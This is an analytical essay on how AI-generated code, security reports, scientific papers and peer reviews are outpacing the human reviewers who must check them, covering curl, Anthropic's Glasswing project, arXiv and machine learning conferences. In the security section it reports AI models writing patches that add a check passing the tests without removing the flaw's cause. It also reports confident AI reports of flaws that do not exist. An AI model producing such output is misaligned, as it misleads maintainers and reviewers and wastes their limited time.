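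The same data suggest why heavy users would stop checking. The median Cursor user generates about 700 lines of code a week, which take two to four hours to review carefully. A user at the 90th percentile generates 9,000 lines, which take 22 to 45 hours, and a user in the top 1% generates 30,000 to 40,000, which take at least 75 hours. Some of those lines never end up in a finished program, but the heaviest users still can't read everything they generate.

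Some users run several AI agents at once. On its Insights Lab page, Cursor reports that 86.6% of its most active tenth of users had started a conversation with one agent while another was still working, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. A user busy with a second agent isn't watching the first and can only check its work afterwards.

In a survey by SonarSource, which sells code-checking tools, 96% of developers didn't fully trust AI-assisted code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always check it before committing it. Public records show even less checking. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents' activity on GitHub, found no recorded review for 93% of the merged pull requests credited to Cursor between August and October 2026. The share was 61% in the more popular projects that Duma and colleagues studied, which are more likely to have a second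 person who can review the code.

People still reject much of agents' work. In June 2026, developers merged 67% of pull requests from one-message conversations with Cursor's cloud agents and 59% of those from conversations of 12 or more messages. A developer who merges a pull request may have judged the program by how it ran, without reading the code, as the compiler and browser teams did.

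## Security flaws found by AI and the people who check and fix them

A developer can test an agent's program by running it. AI systems also produce analyses, and someone has to check whether the claims in them are true. Security reports, which claim that a program has a flaw an attacker could exploit, are a well-documented example.

### What a report costs to check

A maintainer might receive a report that an overlong web address makes a program write outside the memory set aside for it. She first tries to reproduce the problem. If she succeeds, she judges its severity, which depends on whether anyone on the internet could trigger it or only someone who already controls the computer. Then she finds the cause, works out which versions contain it, writes a fix and tests that the fix breaks nothing else. Finally, she publishes an advisory, usually with a CVE record (an entry in the public list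 of known flaws). She normally waits until the fixed version is out, because attackers could use the advisory to exploit the flaw.

A false report needs no fix or advisory, but it can take longer to judge than a true one. A reviewer can confirm a flaw with one working demonstration, but has to rule out every way the claim might be right before rejecting it.

The best figures on the time needed to check security reports come from curl, a program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and games consoles and has an estimated thirty billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that three or four of the seven people on the security team work on each report, for 30 minutes to three hours per person. That makes 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. Only about 5% of the reports in the first half of 2025 were genuine, so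 the team spent 30 to 240 hours for every real flaw. Some members have only three hours a week for curl, which one difficult report could use up.

### curl: better reports and more work

The curl project began paying rewards for genuine security flaws in 2019 and had paid over $90,000 for 81 of them by July 2025. By then about a fifth of all reports were "AI slop", long, confidently written reports of problems that did not exist. The project ended the rewards in January 2026, which Stenberg described as an attempt to reduce the "terror reporting".

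The false reports had almost disappeared by April, when Stenberg described the change in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Removing the money may have helped, but better models are the more likely cause. People from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

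| Period | Reports to curl per week | Share confirmed as flaws | Real flaws per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.5–2 | about 15% | 0.2–0.3 |
| First half of 2025 | about 2 | about 5% | 0.1 |
| Spring 2026 | over 7 | 15–16% | over 1 |

The weekly rates for 2024 and the last column are calculated from Stenberg's other figures. Real flaws were reported about ten times as often in spring 2026 as a year earlier, and each needs a check, a fix and an advisory. By mid-November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 flaws that year, as many as its reward programme had produced in its first six years.

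Eighteen reports arrived on one day in May, which Stenberg compared to two months' worth in 2024. At the 2025 rates, seven reports a week would take 10 to 84 hours, but the team was then rejecting 95% of reports and had few fixes to write. Stenberg typically works 50 hours a week on curl. He was now spending nearly all his days on security reports and working longer than ever before.

Some other projects have stopped accepting outsiders' code, but curl can't refuse security reports permanently, because another organisation can issue the CVE record for a real flaw that curl ignores. The project did refuse all reports in July, during the *curl summer of bliss* (2026), and the maintainers caught up on features and code they had neglected. Stenberg thought this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though he couldn't yet tell whether attackers had benefited.

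The pause did not solve the problem. In October curl prepared a release with fixes for 22 flaws, including its first high-severity flaw in three years. To keep the queue from growing, it also began requiring people that month to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers get slightly longer to exploit a flaw. The project has also tightened its definition of a vulnerability.

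In November Anthropic's new scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the curl team judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the patch proposed in the last report would have introduced the flaw it warned about. So 91% of the reports identified a real problem, and 11% identified a vulnerability. Eleven of the bugs had not yet been fixed when Stenberg wrote.

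### Project Glasswing

That scanner grew out of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 so that selected organisations could use its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. Outsiders can't check that number, because companies mostly fix their own products privately.

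Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of totals for the flaws it finds itself in open-source projects, and a ledger with one entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. The table compares the dashboard's first totals for reported and patched flaws, which Openwall (2026) preserved, with Anthropic's latest count. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) provides the first total of candidates.

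| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average increase per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 | 640 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 150 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 23 |

Anthropic calls human checking "the rate limiting step". Six outside security firms reproduce the candidate flaws and write the reports, and by November they had examined 6,376 candidates, or 17% of the total. Checking limits how many reports go out, but maintainers already receive more than they can patch. Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week, and 23 a week were patched. If the firms checked twice as many candidates, the maintainers' backlog would grow faster and the number of patches might not change. At 23 patches a week, the 4,458 reported flaws without a patch would take almost four years to clear, assuming all of them need one and no more arrive.

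Anthropic has started to bypass the firms. By October it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports directly to maintainers who asked to receive everything, as Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. In November the dashboard showed only 3,225 direct reports. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic had stopped counting many reports that duplicated its other reports, and some that it had withdrawn. If that explains the whole drop, roughly a third of the unchecked reports were mistakes or repeats that a quick check could have caught.

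The reports that the firms do check look much better, with a true positive rate of 94.2%. But that rate includes real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. It is therefore more comparable to the 91% at curl than to the 11%, which matters more to a maintainer deciding what to do first.

### How disclosure delays affect the ledger

Critics of Glasswing most often quote the figure 217. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, found that many ledger entries marked "fixed" in November, with 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Both 217 and the higher figure of 629 come from Anthropic's update of 2 November. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 629 flaws have a patch, but only 217 of those are marked "fixed" in the ledger.

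Disclosure rules probably explain most of the difference. Maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw, with a possible 14-day extension, and the ledger omits the project and bug type until that window closes. Anthropic also updates the ledger in large batches, which were months apart at first. A flaw patched in October may therefore not be listed as fixed until the following year.

VulnCheck also counted just 15 new fixes between early September and November, against 11,813 new candidates. Over about the same period, the dashboard's total of patched flaws rose by 208 from the 421 cited in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). That increase is about 14 times VulnCheck's count, but still small compared with the number of new candidates.

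The delay also makes the backlog look worse. More than half of the reports in the November ledger, about 2,800, had been added since early September. Unless Anthropic had sent many of them well before listing them, most of their deadlines had not yet passed. Many of the reports were only weeks old in June, when the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was "weird" that maintainers had patched almost nothing. It would be fairer to count how many of the flaws reported in one month were patched 90 days later, but this is difficult because the ledger is updated in batches.

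Waiting to report flaws can waste the time spent checking and reporting them. In September, Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

### More flaws on record than people can analyse

The number of new CVE records rose from about 29,000 in 2023 to 40,000 in 2024 and 48,000 in 2025. VulnCheck counted 93,450 between January and 9 November 2026. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* gives more than 100,000 by mid-November. The CVE list was growing by only about 300 records a day, too slowly to explain the difference, so Clubic's total probably uses a wider definition.

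VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Little of it came directly from Anthropic's own models, which VulnCheck credits with 442 CVE records, about 0.5% of the year's total. Many other people use AI to search for flaws, and Stenberg says every report curl received in the months before October involved AI.

Triage was already behind before the surge. The US National Vulnerability Database, whose analysts add severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records, built up a large backlog in 2024. In April 2026 NIST, which runs the database, began prioritizing flaws that attackers are known to exploit and flaws in government or critical software. Other records still appear in the database but may wait indefinitely for an analyst.

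Ranking flaws in this way makes sense if most of them never do any harm. Clubic reports VulnCheck's estimate that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of Anthropic's 442. At curl, people can quickly judge that over 90% of submissions are below high severity. The number of unfixed flaws therefore doesn't by itself measure the danger, and a team that fixes the worst 5% first may remove most of the risk.

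But the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4% while the total has doubled. At that rate, attackers exploit about 1,400 of this year's flaws, compared with about 670 of last year's. Nobody knows in advance which ones, and somebody has to examine a report before ranking it. AI is still poor at ranking, and a ranking that marks nearly everything as urgent saves no time. Where Garrity could compare ratings of the same flaws, Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

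### Whether AI also speeds up fixing

Large companies are fixing far more flaws than before. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any previous full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). That was over twice as many as maintainers across 680 open-source projects had patched from Anthropic's reports since the programme began. Anthropic also reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster. These companies are Anthropic's partners, so it has chosen favourable examples, but Microsoft's total is hard to explain without much faster fixing. Large companies can assign paid engineers to the work.

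AI now also does some of the volunteers' work. Stenberg says reports often include a good demonstration of the flaw, which used to be hard to produce. Several of the patches suggested for curl were almost exactly right. More often, maintainers had to read an overlong report and write the fix themselves.

A patch can also look right and leave the flaw open. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, security researchers at the password company 1Password, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious, complex flaws. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, they report that both models had a low rate of complete fixes. The models often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. The researchers picked difficult cases, so the result is weak evidence about simple bugs, but a bad patch does the most damage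 in cases like these.

For open-source software, the bottleneck is the maintainers' work between receiving a report and releasing a tested fix. More careful preparation of reports can help. KIberblick runs a small AI scanning project that checks every finding and attaches evidence before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them, compared with 12% of those in Anthropic's count. Both send about eight reports per project, so volume per project can't explain the gap, though Anthropic's reports may be newer and its flaws harder to fix. KIberblick is also promoting its own product, and its sample is very small. Still, with thousands of reports already waiting, Anthropic would probably get more flaws fixed by sending tested patches or paying maintainers than by finding another 10,000 candidates.

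## Scientific papers: submissions against moderators and referees

Scientific papers, like security reports, contain claims that someone has to check. Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists mostly share new papers on arXiv, a free website, before journals review them. Volunteer moderators decide whether each paper belongs there. Referees, called reviewers at conferences, later judge whether it is sound and worth publishing. Both groups receive far more papers than they did in 2023.

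### arXiv's second doubling

In 2023 arXiv received 208,493 new papers, or about 17,400 a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives most of the monthly totals since then, and *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) gives the latest.

| Month | Papers submitted |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| October 2023 (a record then) | 20,710 |
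| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 |

Submissions to arXiv doubled over the eight years to September 2024, then doubled again in two years. Much of the second doubling must be very recent, because submissions averaged only about 22,000 a month between the end of 2023 and 12 March 2026. Over that period, the total rose from about 2.4 million papers to 2.98 million, according to arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* page.

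### What moderators check

Moderation is much lighter than peer review. A moderator, an expert in the field, checks that a paper is in the right category, looks like scholarly work and contains something original. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, says in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026) that papers by established authors usually go through unless something looks wrong, while moderators examine newcomers' papers more carefully. For most papers, he says, a quick look at the title and abstract is enough, and the moderator often knows the authors. A smaller fraction go on hold because they may be in the wrong category, out of scope or nonsense.

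arXiv had 205 moderators in 2023, which comes to 101 papers each that October. If the number hasn't changed, each had about 206 in October 2026. Seventeen moderators joined in 2023, and even if 17 more had joined every year since and nobody had left, each would still have had about 165.

The work per paper has grown too. arXiv's staff and moderators handled just over 3,000 support tickets in October 2023 and almost 9,000 in September 2026, so tickets roughly tripled while papers doubled. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier (2026) in July that rejection rates had risen and that the number of papers on hold had risen even faster. Data & Society, a research institute, suggests that each paper takes more work because AI writes fluently. Moderators used to catch many bad papers by their clumsy writing, but now they have to read past the abstract and judge the argument.

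Smaller sites have had the same trouble. According to engrXiv's *wrap of 2025* (2025), moderators at the engineering site declined roughly half of all submissions after a wave of papers that sounded technical but made no sense.

### The limit of two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, nobody may submit more than two papers to arXiv in a calendar month or have more than three active submissions at once. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded it. Boboris calls the new rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

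Gault (2026) quotes another reason from Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council. He says a fairly small group of authors submits many poor papers and takes up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which can delay everyone else's papers by days or weeks. arXiv also complains of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several articles.

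It had already tried narrower rules. In late 2025 it stopped accepting literature surveys and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author. Since May, authors have risked a one-year suspension for submitting unchecked AI text, but only if the evidence is unmistakable, such as references to papers that don't exist.

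Submissions still rose by 4% in the first month of the limit. One month is too short to judge its effect, especially since October was also the busiest month of 2023. But co-authors can easily get around the limit by taking turns submitting, since it applies to the person who submits the paper, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out the day after it began. The limit could help without lowering the total much if it keeps out the papers that take longest to judge.

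Avasthi (2026) objects that the volunteers' hours now determine how much science arXiv publishes each month, and that even rejected papers count towards an author's limit of two. She is right that the rule treats careless and productive authors alike. It is hardest on someone who works alone and uses AI well, because a large collaboration can rotate its submitters. But arXiv can't easily tell careless authors from productive ones without reading their papers, and it doesn't have enough people to do that.

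### How much of the text AI writes

*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) estimates the share of AI-written papers on arXiv from titles and abstracts, using two detectors. Alpha counts the adjectives in a large group of papers and estimates the mixture of human and AI writing that best explains the counts, without classifying individual papers. Pangram, a commercial program, classifies each text separately.

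To measure false alarms, they ran both on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, when the true share should have been close to zero. Pangram flagged nothing. Alpha attributed 1.9% of ordinary research papers to AI, and 13.1% of surveys and position papers, so they corrected its later results. If the detector misses no AI text, the correction is:

true share = (measured share − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

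A measured share of 20% would become 18.5% for research papers but only 7.9% for surveys. These are their estimates for computer science, with Alpha's corrected:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers, Alpha | 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Research papers, Pangram | 2.7% | 23.3% |
| Surveys and position papers, Alpha | 12.9% | 28.2% |
| Surveys and position papers, Pangram | 7.4% | 43.3% |

The two detectors give very different estimates for surveys, but both estimates at least doubled in two years. AI wrote a larger share of surveys than of research papers, but there are so many more research papers that almost six times as many of them were AI-written. arXiv's rule against surveys therefore didn't apply to most AI-written papers.

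Nobody knows how many AI-written abstracts from 2025 the detectors missed, because there is no set of recent papers with known authorship to test them on. The estimates also don't show whether AI did the research. A careful researcher who writes poor English may use AI for the abstract, and a person may write the abstract for an analysis that an AI system did. As with Google's code, the share of AI-written abstracts doesn't show how many of the papers would have been written without AI.

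If arXiv had kept growing at its average pace from 2016 to 2024, it would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026. It received about 15,600 more than that, and these extra papers were 39% of the total. AI-written papers could account for all of them only if AI wrote at least 39% of arXiv's papers by then. That is conceivable, since the share in computer science was already around a fifth in 2025. But AI also lets researchers finish more papers that they write themselves, and more people may have entered the field, which could also explain some of the increase.

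Avasthi says submissions to arXiv's AI category rose more than sixfold in two years. Gault reports a sixfold rise for computer science as a whole, but that can't be right if computer science made up even a third of arXiv's submissions in 2024. Six times that third would be more than the whole site received in September 2026.

### Conferences

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, which count both their submissions and their reviewers. The big machine learning conferences were growing fast long before AI could write a paper. NeurIPS, one of the largest, had 1,678 submissions in 2014, according to *The ML Community Must Build an AI-Augmented Peer-Review Ecosystem* (2025), and 12,343 in 2023, growth of about 25% a year. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (Zhong, 2026) gives totals of 15,671 for 2024 and 21,575 for 2025. At the earlier rate, NeurIPS would have had about 19,200 submissions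 in 2025, so the old trend accounts for about three quarters of the increase since 2023.

*The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) attributes that trend to the number of people entering AI research and to funding that depends on frequent publication. AI tools may have added more than the remaining quarter, since growth of 25% a year was unlikely to continue indefinitely. Still, NeurIPS is poor evidence that AI-written papers have overwhelmed reviewers.

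Theoretical computer science is a better test of AI's effect on submissions. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) found that theory publications grew fairly steadily over a decade in which AI publications grew almost exponentially. STOC, a leading theory conference, received about 800 submissions for each of its previous two editions, but the public list for STOC 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. An influx of theorists can't explain a doubling within a year, and the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

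The doubling came despite rules that should have discouraged authors. STOC now allows each author five submissions, publishes every submission with its authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. The video is a clever requirement because it takes more of the author's time than the reviewer's. Someone who submits a proof they can't follow will struggle to explain it, and a reviewer may notice this in minutes, whereas finding an error in the proof could take days. Reviewers still have to check the proofs of authors who explain their work well.

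### Reviewer hours

A conference paper needs about three reviews. Balazs Aczel and colleagues assumed six hours per review in their 2021 estimate of the worldwide cost of peer review. At that rate, reviewing one paper takes about 18 hours.

| Conference | Submissions | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | 12,343 | 222,000 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 388,000 |
| STOC, each of the two previous editions | about 800 | 14,400 |
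| STOC 2027 | 1,665 | 30,000 |

By that estimate, reviewing for NeurIPS grew from about 115 years of full-time work to about 200. These totals are rough, and six hours is surely too low for a long proof, but the percentage growth is the same however long a review takes, as long as the time per paper hasn't changed.

The load is heaviest for senior area chairs, who oversee the final decisions at NeurIPS. There were 195 of them in 2024, or one for every 80 papers. With the same number in 2025, each would have had 111 papers. Zhong argues that hardly any of them can read that many papers and their reviews, so they rely on the reviewers' numerical scores.

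Even a large drop in the thoroughness of reviews might not show in which papers are accepted, because decisions were already inconsistent. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers. One committee would have rejected about 57% of those the other accepted.

### Reviews that AI writes

Some reviewers cope by having AI write the review. Before 2022 almost nobody did. By 2025 AI wrote about 20% of the reviews at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, and 12% at the journal Nature Communications, according to a table of studies in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026). *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* cites an earlier estimate that AI had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in reviews for AI conferences. AI use peaked close to the deadline, which suggests that reviewers turn to it when they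 run out of time.

These shares depend heavily on the detector. *Sem-Detect* (2026) ran two of them on the reviews of about 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026.

| Detector | Fully AI-written | Written by a person, polished by AI | Written by a person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Nobody knows how many of these reviews AI actually wrote. The two detectors give roughly similar estimates of the share that involved AI in some way (56% and 66%), but their estimates of the share written outright by AI differ almost fivefold. The latter share matters more for reviewer capacity, because a person who uses AI to fix their grammar has still read the paper. With three reviews per paper, an average of 2.3 came from people by EditLens's estimate and 2.85 by Sem-Detect's.

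Other detectors have done worse. One biomedical study in the same table found that existing tools mistook 82.8% of AI-written reviews for human ones. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026), which also studied ICLR and Nature Communications, trained its detector on reviews from a single model, so it may not work as well on reviews from other models.

ICML, a third big machine learning conference, caught far fewer AI-written reviews in 2026. It had a policy against them, and a hidden watermark flagged about 1% of all reviews. The conference rejected about 2% of submissions over violations. The policy probably deterred some people, and others may have known how to avoid the watermark, so 1% is best read as a minimum.

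A review that an AI system writes under a person's name is worse for a conference than the same text labelled as AI-written, because the organisers count it as one of the paper's three human reviews and don't know to look for another.

### When authors review in return

The usual answer to rising submissions is that every author is also a potential reviewer. *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026) explains that if each paper takes three reviews, its author should write three in return. Review capacity then grows with submissions, which isn't possible with arXiv's volunteer moderators. Several conferences already require authors to review. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main language-technology conferences, rejects the papers of authors who refuse.

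Whether this works depends on why submissions grew. Suppose 1,000 people each submit one paper and spend 18 hours on three reviews. If another 1,000 people do the same, the total work doubles, but each person still spends 18 hours. If the original 1,000 instead use AI to write two papers each, everyone has to spend 36 hours reviewing. AI may have saved them more than that in writing, but they have to be willing to spend the time on other people's papers. Most of NeurIPS's growth seems to come from more people submitting, while on arXiv, Boboris describes a sharp rise in the number of submissions per author.

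New authors also don't become good reviewers at once. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) reports that some conferences have relaxed their eligibility rules for reviewers as submissions surged. Someone who used AI to write a paper they don't understand can submit the three required reviews, but the reviews won't be very useful, and they may well have AI write those too.

Zhong calls compulsory reviewing a "slow-acting poison". Many authors contributed only a specialised part of their paper and can't judge other papers in the field, yet the AAAI conference told reviewers to do their best even outside their expertise. People who review only to protect their own submissions will do the minimum. Conferences can punish the worst cases. In 2025 the computer vision conference CVPR rejected 19 otherwise accepted papers because their authors had been negligent reviewers. But negligence is much harder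 to prove when a review is vague than when it is missing.

The arithmetic also assumes that each paper goes through review only once. Authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference with few changes. At three reviews per submission, a paper submitted three times takes nine reviews, and its authors would have to write nine to make up for them. A rule that only requires each author to be available to review doesn't ensure that they do.

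Limiting submissions per author may not help conferences much either. At ICLR 2025 the most prolific author had their name on 42 papers, but nobody was first author on more than seven. The first author is usually the person who did most of the work. Zhong suspects that under a strict limit, the busiest co-authors would take their names off some papers, which would still be submitted. STOC's limit of five papers per author may have the same weakness.

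He proposes rewarding reviewers with points instead. A standard review would earn one point. A reviewer could use 5 points to skip an assignment, and an author could use 50 to get an extra expert opinion on a disputed paper. This could attract capable researchers who now avoid reviewing, and it would let organisers penalise a careless review without rejecting anyone's paper. But to award the points fairly, someone would have to judge the quality of tens of thousands of reviews, and the area chairs best placed to do that are already short of time.
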